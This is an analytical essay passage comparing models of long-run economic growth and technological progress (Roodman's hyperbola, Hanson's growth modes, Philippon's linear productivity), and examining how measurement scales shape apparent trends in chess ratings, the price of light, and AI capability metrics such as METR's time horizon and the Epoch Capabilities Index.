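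### Roodman's random histories

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied a similar idea to gross world product, the total output of the world economy. David Roodman was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. His growth equation is roughly

g = s × y^B,

where g is the growth rate, y is output and s is a constant. Here B is an exponent. If it is 0, growth is exponential, and if it is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output. Any value above 0 leads to a finite-time singularity. In a reply to Garfinkel, a critic whose objections to the historical data appear below, Roodman gives an estimate of about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%.

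Roodman's main innovation was his treatment of chance. Earlier researchers usually fitted a smooth curve and treated any deviation from it as error. In his model, a plague or a run of good harvests changes the size of the economy, which in turn changes its later growth rate. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories. When Roodman restarted it from 10,000 BC, growth took off before AD 1 in about a quarter of the runs.

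Almost every run of Roodman's model that starts from the present ends in an explosion, and the median date of the explosion is 2047. According to Davidson's post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

A rough calculation that ignores random shocks puts the time left before the singularity at 1/(B × g), where g is the annual growth rate. With B at 0.55, growth of 30% a year leaves about six years, and growth of 3% leaves about 61. For the singularity to come in 2047, the median date, growth around 2020 would have to have been between 6% and 7% a year. The actual rate was about half that, so the median date depends on growth soon returning to a trend it has been well below for decades.

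Roodman does not think that output will become infinite. He takes the explosion in his equations as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He also found that his model, when fitted only to data up to 1700, gave a probability of only about one in ten to output as high as that reached in 1820. Growth may therefore have accelerated in bursts, and Roodman puts significant weight on the possibility that all of those bursts are in the past.

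Roodman nevertheless argues that even a little confidence in the model should change our expectations, because its average forecast for future output is infinite. Combining it with a forecast of stagnation still gives an infinite average, even if the model gets only a tiny weight. But the average is infinite only because the equation allows infinite output, which Roodman agrees can't happen. With any physical limit on output, the average would be finite and would depend mostly on where someone set the limit. His weaker conclusion, that people should take very fast growth more seriously than the last few decades suggest, doesn't depend on the average being infinite.

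### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes the same long record without a singularity. Hanson proposes that the economy usually grows exponentially, but that on rare occasions a new way of producing things starts to grow much faster than the old one and eventually dominates. The figures below come from the May 2000 version.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant |
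|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

In Hanson's model, world output would double every 6.3 years once the industrial mode had fully taken over, but it has never doubled that fast. He thought the changeover would be slow because farming and industry complement each other. Farming replaced hunting more abruptly because the two compete for land and labour.

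Hanson's curve had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But his curve had eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three, and a curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better even when it is wrong.

Growth since 2000 provides another test of Hanson's formula, in which the growth rate is halfway between the old and new rates when the two modes contribute equally. The industrial rate is about 11% a year and the farming rate is close to zero, so world output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year around 2020. Over the preceding decade it grew by 3% to 4% a year. This counts against the 6.3-year doubling time, though it doesn't refute the general idea of separate modes.

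Hanson used the earlier transitions to forecast another. The doubling time shortened by a factor of about 240 from hunting to farming and 150 from farming to industry. He also included the growth of animal brains before humans, which gave a factor of about 160 for the transition to hunting. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

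The forecast's precision is misleading because the forecast assumes that a new mode is possible, that it will resemble the earlier ones, and that three cases, one of which concerns brains instead of economies, are enough to show what is normal. The dates are even less convincing, because if the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming mode, the next one would have begun in 1976 or 1996. In the December version of the paper, Hanson (2000) says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

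Roodman objects that Hanson's model doesn't include what causes a new growth mode to begin. Taken literally, the model implies that the industrial economy already existed two million years ago, at a minute size, and has been growing at its own rate ever since. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or density. That is reasonable, but the fitted curves don't identify the size needed for the next mode. Roodman also points out that the pattern could continue beyond the next mode. If each mode passes more quickly than the last and multiplies growth by a hundred or more, a long enough series of them approaches a singularity as well.

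### Steady growth since 1870

American income per person rose about 17-fold between 1870 and 2014, or roughly 2% a year. The Great Depression and the Second World War moved income far from its earlier path, but it afterwards returned close to it. Income over the whole period forms a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, which makes it one of the best examples of exponential growth in economic history.

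In 1995 Charles Jones, whose research equation Ord uses, showed that the number of scientists and engineers doing research had risen several-fold since 1950 while growth stayed about the same. This rules out the simplest explanation, that a fixed number of researchers improves technology by a fixed percentage every year, because growth should then have risen several-fold too.

Jones proposed what economists call semi-endogenous growth. Technology comes from research within the economy, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers rises. Dividing his equation by the level of technology A gives

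growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β,

where L is now the number of researchers. As ideas accumulate, A^β rises and pulls the growth rate down, so L^λ has to rise equally fast to keep it constant. If research effort grows at the rate n, the steady growth rate of technology is therefore

g = λn/β.

For example, if λ is 1 and β is 3, research effort must grow by 4.5% a year to keep technology growing by 1.5%.

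In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated research effort by dividing spending on research by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, but sustaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the start. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth per unit of research effort has fallen by a factor of 41.

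Those last two numbers show that productivity growth fell by almost half. So American income has grown fairly steadily, but the technology behind it has improved a little less steadily. Rising education and a larger share of people in paid work also contributed to income.

This explanation weakens the case for assuming that growth will continue at the same rate. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of America's 2% growth rate to population growth. Most of the rest came from more schooling, a larger share of workers doing research, and better use of talented people whom employers once excluded. None of these can keep increasing forever, since each has an upper limit. Jones also describes forces that could help sustain growth, since China and India are still adding large numbers of researchers and machines may take over part of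 the work.

### Philippon's straight line

In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon argues that technology has not grown exponentially even in modern times. He studied total factor productivity. In the usual model it rises by a constant percentage. In his, it rises by a constant amount:

dA/dt = c.

Suppose productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points every year. It grows by 2% in the first year, but after fifty years it has reached 200, and 2 points is only 1%. The growth rate keeps falling even though the yearly gain stays the same.

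Philippon compared linear and exponential models of productivity on American data since the Second World War and on records for 23 countries going back to 1890. The linear model usually fitted the data better and gave better forecasts, while the exponential model tended to predict too much growth in later decades. If productivity grows linearly, its percentage growth rate falls over time, so the slowdown since the 1970s needs no special explanation. Nordhaus's finding that American productivity growth was fastest in the 1950s is also consistent with linear growth.

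Income per person still grows faster than a straight line in Philippon's model, because businesses invest in more equipment as technology improves. If capital receives a third of all income, output per worker eventually rises with productivity to the power of 1.5, so doubling productivity raises output per worker about 2.8-fold. This partly explains why income can look more exponential than technology does.

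One reason not to read too much into the straight line is that Philippon needs several of them. The yearly gains became larger in the United States around 1930, and his longer European record has breaks around 1650 and 1830. Each line is steeper than the last, so together they form an accelerating curve. The model describes the periods between breaks well, but it doesn't predict when the next break will come or how large it will be.

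Whether the line is straight also depends on how economists measure technology. They can treat it as something that multiplies all output, as Philippon does, or as something that makes each worker more effective. The second measure is the first raised to the power of 1.5, so if the first is a straight line, the second curves upwards. Exponential growth would be exponential on either measure. Philippon's evidence against a constant percentage growth rate therefore holds on both, but his claim that technology advances by equal steps depends on using the first.

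His results also affect how to read the evidence on research. Bloom and his colleagues divide the percentage growth of productivity by the number of researchers. If ideas add to productivity instead of multiplying it, a fixed team making equally large discoveries every year would appear less productive over time. But this explains only a small part of the decline they find. Since the 1930s, yearly additions to productivity have grown far less than the 23-fold increase in researchers, so each researcher adds much less than before even in absolute terms.

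### How much the old data can show

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the records before about 1500 are too poor to show whether growth followed a hyperbola or jumped late. He says Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

Most of the long series share a source. Angus Maddison compiled the standard history of world output. For his population figures before 1500, he drew heavily on the 1978 *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Kremer used the same atlas. Brad De Long, whose output series Hanson used, calculated early output from population, so his figures are not an independent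 check either.

McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that there was really nothing on which to base calculations for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they gave numbers anyway. They assigned the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 to about a third of all countries. They also defended their low world total for the year 1 partly on the grounds that it fitted "the sort of exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". Anyone who uses their figures to test whether early growth was exponential is therefore partly testing an assumption built into them.

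Whether population growth appears to speed up or slow down after the year 1 depends on the estimate for that year. Kremer's series puts world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and every 1,130 years after it, which looks like acceleration. Some historians put the figure for the year 1 at 300 million or more. With 300 million, the doubling time is about 1,600 years before the year 1 and 3,000 years after it, so growth slows down.

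Garfinkel also fitted a growth equation to the population data up to 1700. He estimated that the exponent, which is 0 for exponential growth and 1 for Kremer's hyperbola, was between −0.2 and 0.5. This range is consistent with exponential growth or a weaker hyperbola, but not with Kremer's exact version. Garfinkel gives the result little weight because the data are bad.

He prefers to see the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth works. Before it, nearly all energy came from plants, through food, fodder or firewood, which limited how much each person could produce. The change began in Britain even though China had roughly thirty times as many people, which would be surprising if population were the main cause of invention.

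Roodman and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel. Roodman's best point is that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the exponent is 1, although any exponent above 0 leads to a singularity. Rejecting Kremer's model would therefore not rule out Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism, but the range he found also includes 0, so the early data don't favour Roodman's estimate either.

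In reply, Christiano concedes that the data for the years 1 to 1500 may be useless, but he thinks losing them changes little. Growth was certainly faster after 1500 than before, and it kept accelerating for centuries instead of jumping from one constant rate to another. He also objects to giving every century equal weight. If growth tends to accelerate once every few doublings, ten thousand years with few doublings contain less evidence than the last three hundred.

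The gradual acceleration after 1500 counts against a sudden jump. It is weaker evidence against the kind of transition Garfinkel has in mind, which took several centuries. He adds that part of the early growth came from a single event, the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes in Europe and Asia. Christiano's argument about doublings is sound if acceleration depends on the size of the economy, but whether it does is in dispute.

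The economic historian Anton Howes argues that each invention brings a limited gain. A tractor, for example, can replace a plough only once on each farm. Growth looks exponential when many such gains come in quick succession. A great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown in total output, because most people worked on the land. Smooth growth in total output can therefore hide sudden changes, and a jump may come long after the inventions that caused it.

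In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who has often used the hyperbolic account of history in his writing, calls its fit reasonable but ambiguous. That seems right, because the record clearly rules out one constant growth rate for all of history but is consistent with either a noisy hyperbola or a few separate accelerations.

### The next fifty years

The descriptions lead to very different forecasts for 2076. For the last three rows of the table, I assume that income per person is now growing by 2% a year.

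| Description | Quantity | Change from 2026 to 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, Roodman's median | World output | Infinite in 2047 and undefined afterwards |
| Industrial mode at Hanson's full rate | World output | About 250-fold |
| Constant exponential | Income per person | 2.7-fold |
| Straight-line productivity | Income per person | 2.2-fold |
| Growth falls to 1% at once | Income per person | 1.6-fold |

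Under a new mode of the kind Hanson imagined, output would grow far faster than in any other row of the table. If it doubled every two weeks, it would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. The last row shows what could happen if research effort grew much more slowly than in the past, as semi-endogenous theory allows.

Philippon's straight-line model and the constant exponential give similar results over fifty years, but over two centuries income would rise about 7-fold under the straight line and 52-fold under the exponential. The choice between them matters a great deal for forecasting the year 2226, but for planning a pension system it matters less than ordinary uncertainty about growth.

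Population growth will add little to any of these figures. The United Nations expects world population to rise by about a quarter by the 2070s and to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If income per person grew at a constant 2% a year, world output in the 2070s would be a little more than three times today's.

Davidson's post on Roodman's model explains how one theory can account for both why growth accelerated in ancient times and why it has been steady in modern times. When ideas get harder to find, exponential growth requires an exponentially growing number of researchers. As long as extra output led to more people, the number of potential inventors grew faster and faster, and so did the economy. Once richer parents began to have fewer children, that feedback stopped, and growth in the leading economies settled at a roughly constant rate.

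On this account, growth follows the hyperbola when an economy can turn its output into more inventors, but families no longer respond to higher output by having more children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* suggests that this limit might not apply if machines could replace human labour, because a company could then use its revenue to buy computers that work as researchers. The ancient record would be relevant again, but only as an example of how strong such feedback can be, since the cost of a machine researcher and the difficulty of the remaining discoveries don't depend on how many people lived in the year 1.

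## Whether technological progress is a quantity that can grow exponentially

Technology, unlike people or dollars, has no obvious unit, and the choice of unit can determine the shape of its growth curve. Even Philippon's straight line for productivity becomes a curve under a different measure. More drastic changes of scale can turn any rising curve into any other. Suppose engineers rate the same machine once a year on three scales.

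| Year | First scale | Second scale | Third scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 60 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | Infinite |

Progress is linear on the first scale, exponential on the second, and hyperbolic on the third, with a finite-time singularity in year 5. The columns contain the same information, because the second number is always 2 to the power of the first, and the third is 60 divided by the difference between 5 and the first. If the engineers know only that the machine improved every year, they have no reason to prefer one scale over another, and the question of whether its progress was exponential has no answer.

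Growth rates are percentages, and percentages make sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Length, weight and price have such scales. Changing the unit of length from metres to feet multiplies every value by the same number, so the growth rate doesn't change. Temperature in degrees Celsius has no true zero. If water warms from 10 °C to 20 °C and then to 40 °C, the Celsius reading doubles twice, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50, 68 and 104 degrees, which don't double. On both scales the second rise is twice as large as the first, so a scale with equal intervals can show that change is speeding up, but it can't give a growth rate.

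### Chess ratings

Chess shows how one record can produce three of the curves. Players have ratings on the Elo scale, and if one player leads another by D points, the odds of winning are

10^(D/400) to 1,

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points therefore brings about 64% of the available points. Now imagine a program that starts level with a human champion and gains 50 points a year while the champion stays the same.

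| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The chess rating rises in a straight line. The odds grow exponentially, doubling about every 2.4 years. The share of points follows the upper half of a logistic curve, so a reader who saw only that column might conclude that progress had almost stopped. Ord thinks it is unclear whether progress in chess is better described as linear or exponential.

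Of the three, the odds are the best candidate for a ratio scale of playing strength. A player with odds of zero always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. But strength in this sense may not be what people mean by being good at chess. In *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, Lewis (2026) points out that the best programs would never lose to a human. Measured by the odds, they are millions of times better than humans, or infinitely better. Lewis attributes this more to avoiding clear mistakes than to brilliant moves, and he doubts that avoiding mistakes should count for nearly everything.

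### The price of light

Some technologies do have a natural unit. In a study from the 1990s, Nordhaus measured the cost of light itself instead of the cost of candles, lamp oil or electricity. His unit was 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a bright household bulb gives in an hour. In 1800, an American who used tallow candles had to work more than five hours to buy that much light. In 1992, with a compact fluorescent bulb, it took less than half a second of work. An hour of work bought about 45,000 times as much light as before, an average of one doubling about every 12 years.

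The price of light in money fell about 325-fold, from 40 cents to about an eighth of a cent. Nordhaus calculated that a price index built by the usual methods would have risen three- to fivefold. The two results differ by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. The usual index tracks the prices of the things people buy to make light. When households switch from gas to electricity, statisticians start tracking the price of electricity, but the index never includes the saving from the switch.

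The amount of light has a true zero, so its growth rates are meaningful. But light can be measured per hour of work or per dollar, and the two measures give different rates, both correct. Because wages rose, light per hour of work grew faster (almost 6% a year) than light per dollar (about 3%).

Light is also only one service, and a figure for technology as a whole requires a weight for each good and service. If a household spends 1% of its budget on light and the price of light falls by 6% in a year, the household saves 0.06% of its budget. Nordhaus roughly guessed how much similar errors might affect other goods. By conventional measures, American real wages rose about 13-fold between 1800 and 1992, or 1.3% a year. With his corrections, they rose between 40-fold and 190-fold, or between 1.9% and 2.8% a year. Economists could therefore be wrong by a factor of two about the growth rate of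 living standards, even with good records of wages and prices.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil tried to plot progress as a whole using major events, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. For each event, he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink towards the present.

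The physicist Modis had collected some of these data himself. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) drew 28 milestones, most of them clusters of related events, from thirteen sources. He defined the complexity that a milestone adds as its importance divided by the time until the next one, and assumed that all the milestones were equally important. Complexity is then the inverse of that time, so the vertical axis shows only how closely the chosen events are spaced.

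Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the data. Both fit the past about equally well, except that the exponential overestimates the most recent value. The exponential predicts the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic predicts the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis reports that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential appeared, and concludes that the pace of change has reached its peak.

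His exponential is more extreme than it seems because it is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite time, and infinitely many milestones would have happened by some date in 2021. The same thing happens in Solomonoff's example of computers that speed up their own improvement. Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every ten years implies no such date, but from the same starting point it also gives about five milestones by 2021, so their absence would count against him too.

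Whether they are absent depends on what counts as a milestone. Modis writes that recent years have brought many small ones but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". A supporter of Kurzweil could nominate the smartphone, gene editing and large language models, and neither side has a rule for deciding which ones count. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) accused Kurzweil and his followers of neglecting precise definitions, careful data checking and uncertainty estimates. The criticism is fair, but much of it applies equally to the 28 milestones and the logistic curve Modis drew through them.

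A more basic problem is that people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose someone chooses one event from ten billion years ago, one from a billion, one from a hundred million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time from the earlier event to the present, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, whatever the events were. An author who chose events the same way in 1900 would have found history accelerating towards 1900.

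Kurzweil answered that fifteen separate lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, show the same trend. But nearly all their compilers lived in the same period and looked back from about the same date, so combining the lists doesn't remove the bias they share. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, finds that a simple hyperbola fits Kurzweil's series extremely well, with a singularity around 2029. He interprets that date as a turning point after which change slows down. A list biased towards recent events would also fit a hyperbola well, with a singularity soon after the list was compiled, so the fit doesn't show whether change really accelerated or the compilers just remembered recent events better.

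Some of the acceleration is surely real, since farming, writing and printing followed one another much faster than the major steps in biological evolution. The plot doesn't show how much of it would remain without the effect of memory.

### Papers and discoveries

Scientific papers are easier to count than milestones, and their number has grown exponentially for most of the history of modern science. *Life Before Earth* (2013) extends that growth backwards and dates the origin of science to 1710, in Newton's lifetime. An exponential never reaches zero, so this date can only be when the curve falls to about one paper, but journals had been publishing papers since 1665. The article uses such figures to estimate that the complexity of civilisation doubles every 15 to 25 years, and warns against basing that estimate on one technology such as computing. Using several indicators is sensible, but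 it doesn't establish that complexity has a unit of measurement.

Papers also vary in how much knowledge they contain. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in the 1970s that the number of findings grows more slowly the higher the standard they have to meet. He estimated that if science produces N routine results, it produces about the square root of N important ones and the fourth root of N very important ones. By his estimate, the number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of N.

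If the number of papers doubles every 15 years, it grows about a hundredfold in a century. On Rescher's figures, the number of important findings then grows tenfold, and the number of very important ones about threefold. Both still grow exponentially, at a half and a quarter of the rate for papers. First-rate findings grow only linearly, because each 15-year doubling of papers adds the same number of them. Whether science grows exponentially or linearly therefore depends on which findings one counts.

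Rescher's law is plausible, and it agrees with later evidence that research effort has to keep rising to sustain the same progress. But it isn't a measurement like Nordhaus's price of light, because someone has to judge which findings are first-rate. Historians have had less time to recognise the recent ones, which makes recent science look less productive than it was. This bias is the opposite of the one in Kurzweil's plot.

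### Two measures of artificial intelligence

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are two of the most widely used summaries of AI progress. On a chart with linear axes, the time horizon curves upwards like an exponential. The index, for largely the same models, rises in nearly a straight line, although it has become steeper since 2024.

METR gives AI models a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR describes the chance of success with a logistic curve,

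P(success) = σ(α × (log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The number α determines how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. A task with t equal to h has a 50% chance of success, so h is the model's time horizon. METR (2026) warns that the horizon is not the length of time for which an AI system can work on its own. It refers to the amount of human work in the task, which the system may finish much faster.

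The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, and some 200 models. Its equation has the same form:

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the capability of the model and D the difficulty of the benchmark. No one measures D directly. Epoch's software finds the values of C, D and α that together best explain all the scores. The zero and the size of a point are conventions. Epoch once gave OpenAI's model GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, without any change in the model. A 10% rise in the index therefore has no more meaning than a 10% rise in degrees Celsius.

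C in Epoch's equation has the same role as log h in METR's. The charts differ mostly because Epoch publishes C itself, while METR converts log h back into hours. If ability in this sense rises by the same amount every year, Epoch's chart shows a straight line and METR's shows an exponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore uses the logarithm of METR's horizon when it compares the two. The two measures use different tasks, so they don't contain exactly the same information, but a reader's comment on Lewis's essay cites a correlation of 0.85 between them.

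### Whether capability has a scale at all

Lewis argues that neither chart shows the true shape of AI progress. To show how fast capability is growing, a measure must convert test scores into an amount of the skill being tested, and that skill must be proportional to whatever people care about. For example, times over 100 metres can be converted into speed, so a runner who takes 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But a footballer who runs twice as fast as another isn't twice as good at football.

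Both steps are doubtful for AI. In Epoch's equation, a rise from 27% to 50% on a typical benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. These sizes come from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose by convention. Epoch also tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling, which fit the scores almost as well. Lewis accepts that switching between reasonable curves like these would change the details more than the overall trend.

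Lewis is more concerned that the tests change along with the models. Designers write new benchmarks to separate the best current systems from one another. If newer tests pick up smaller differences in ability than older ones did, steady progress may look like acceleration. Lewis suggests that this could be why both measures sped up in 2024. METR's collection combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and he finds that the trend steepens at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones.

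Epoch found an acceleration in three of four measures and links it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those three measures rely mainly on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. The fourth measure, from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Real progress in the skills developers were training would account for this pattern. Lewis's explanation, which he calls far from conclusive, might also account for it.

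Lewis also points to an odd consequence of treating hours as capability. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. That 426-minute gain would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He proposes that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. If so, a steady gain in AI ability would lengthen the horizon exponentially, and the exponential growth would reflect how human task time scales with difficulty rather than how fast AI improves.

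The obvious reply is that time is a natural unit. It has a true zero, employers pay for labour by the hour, and a two-hour task contains twice as much work as a one-hour task. Large tasks consist of smaller ones, as a shopping trip consists of driving to the shop, buying the food and driving home. If each level of complexity combines several tasks from the level below, the time required multiplies from one level to the next. On this view, the hours are the real quantity, and our feeling that Opus 4.6 is only somewhat better than Opus 4.5 may be like our sense of loudness, which responds roughly to the logarithm of the sound's power.

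The reply works for the limited claim that the length of task models can complete with 50% success has doubled. Time is measured on a ratio scale, so "doubled" has a definite meaning, and anyone can check the claim against METR's tasks. The measured length of a task still depends somewhat on who is timed, since METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside testers on tasks from its own code. If outsiders are slower by the same factor on every task, using their times multiplies every measured task length by that factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

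The reply doesn't show that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable or useful. Such a model needs help less often, but each interruption may take longer because there is more work to check. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while the effect of AI on working programmers in METR's studies went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats.

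One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* finds it a bit circular to assume that the logarithm of task length is the natural scale for competence and then discover that competence improves linearly. This objection works against anyone who takes the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart as proof of steady gains in competence. It doesn't affect the claim that the time horizon, measured in hours, grows exponentially, because that claim is about task length and doesn't need a scale of competence.

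Lewis concludes that economic measures are the least bad summary. Revenue and employment are not the same as capability, but they have real units and people care about them directly. They can also grow at absurd rates. One reader replied that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its current trend, it would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years. Revenue is measured on a ratio scale, so the problem with that forecast is the extrapolation rather than the measure.

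### Infinities that come from the measure

Ord shows that taking logarithms removes some kinds of explosive growth but not others. For example, the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, and the logarithm of that is a straight line. So whether such growth is superexponential depends on which of these scales one uses.

Taking the logarithm of a quantity does not remove a finite-time singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. For example, the base-10 logarithm of the hyperbola 1/(T − t), with time in years, is 0 a year before T, about 2.6 a day before and 7.5 a second before. It climbs slowly, but it still passes every number before T. Ord calls two measures "similar" if unlimited growth in either one implies unlimited growth in the other. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one at the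 same time.

Switching between a measure that has a ceiling and one that doesn't can create or remove a singularity. Ord's example is the average time a machine works before it makes a mistake. If a system completes 90% of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a year, it reaches 100% after ten years, and the average time before a mistake becomes infinite.

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
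|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column is exactly 100/(10 − t), where t is the year, so it is a hyperbola with a singularity in year 10. The column beside it is a straight line that reaches 100%. Many systems never become perfectly reliable, but one could. Ord compares this with an early mistake about black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's equations of 1916 seemed to contain a singularity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the coordinates. No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre.

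METR's time horizon is somewhat like the average time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a model never failed at tasks of any length of the kinds in METR's collection. Such a model could still be poor at learning from experience or at original work, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. Ord also doubts that growth in such a measure would greatly shorten each round of AI development, since it measures a duration and not a speed.

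A measure that compares models with people can also become infinite. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, proposes defining the horizon as the task length at which a model and a person are equally likely to succeed, since people also fail more often at longer tasks. The post argues that METR's own measure probably grows exponentially, while this one probably grows hyperbolically, which would take it to infinity at a finite date.

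A simple example shows how that can happen. Let the logarithm of the odds of success be 2 − 0.5 × log₂ t for people and 3 − b × log₂ t for a machine, where t is the length of the task in hours. The two are equal when

log₂ t = 1/(b − 0.5).

If b is 1 today, the machine matches people on tasks of four hours and beats them on shorter ones. If b then falls by 0.1 a year, the horizon is about 10 hours after two years, 1,024 hours after four and infinite after five. Taking the logarithm doesn't help, because it becomes infinite too. The infinite horizon means only that the machine's success rate no longer falls faster than a person's as tasks get longer, so the machine is more reliable than people at every length.

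A commenter on the post objected that b has not changed steadily from one real model to the next, so the date of any such crossing is hard to estimate. The crossing would be important to anyone who does that kind of work, but it could happen while the machine's reliability was rising no faster than in the years before.

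## What a fitted curve can tell us about the coming years

METR's time horizon has doubled several times in a few years, and anyone can extend its curve into the future. The reliability of that forecast depends partly on how long the record is, because very different curves can fit a short record equally well.

### An exponential and a logistic curve from the same start

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially grow at a continuous rate of 7% a year. One grows exponentially, and the other grows logistically with a ceiling of 1,000.

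| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 33 | 32 | 3% |
| 75 | 191 | 160 | 19% |
| 100 | 1,097 | 523 | 110% |
| 150 | 36,316 | 973 | 37-fold |

The percentage gap between the curves is almost exactly the exponential's value as a percentage of the ceiling. In year 50, the exponential is at 3.3% of the ceiling and the curves are 3.2% apart. A single measurement that could be off by 10% can't distinguish the curves until about year 66, and one that could be off by a factor of two can't until about year 99, the inflection point. METR's estimates for recent models are uncertain by about a factor of two. Its January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729.

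Early data contain even less information about the height of the ceiling. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 changes the logistic value in year 50 from 32.1 to 33.0. A forecaster must also estimate the growth rate from the same data, and an exponential that grows at 6.94% instead of 7% also reaches 32.1 in year 50. So fifty years of good measurements could leave open whether growth will stop at 30 times the present level, at 300 times, or not at all.

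### Forecasts of falling costs

Extrapolation has worked fairly well for the cost of many technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules for predicting costs, using yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. One rule was the general form of Moore's law, in which a product's cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under another, Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, the cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles.

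The researchers tested the rules by hindcasting, which meant picking a past year, fitting each rule only to the data before it, and comparing the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast most accurately, with Moore's law close behind. A rule by Nordhaus combined the two, which gave it an extra adjustable number. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

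Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by roughly 0.025 for each additional year ahead. Using data up to 2009, the researchers forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, or a factor of two. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, or a factor of more than five.

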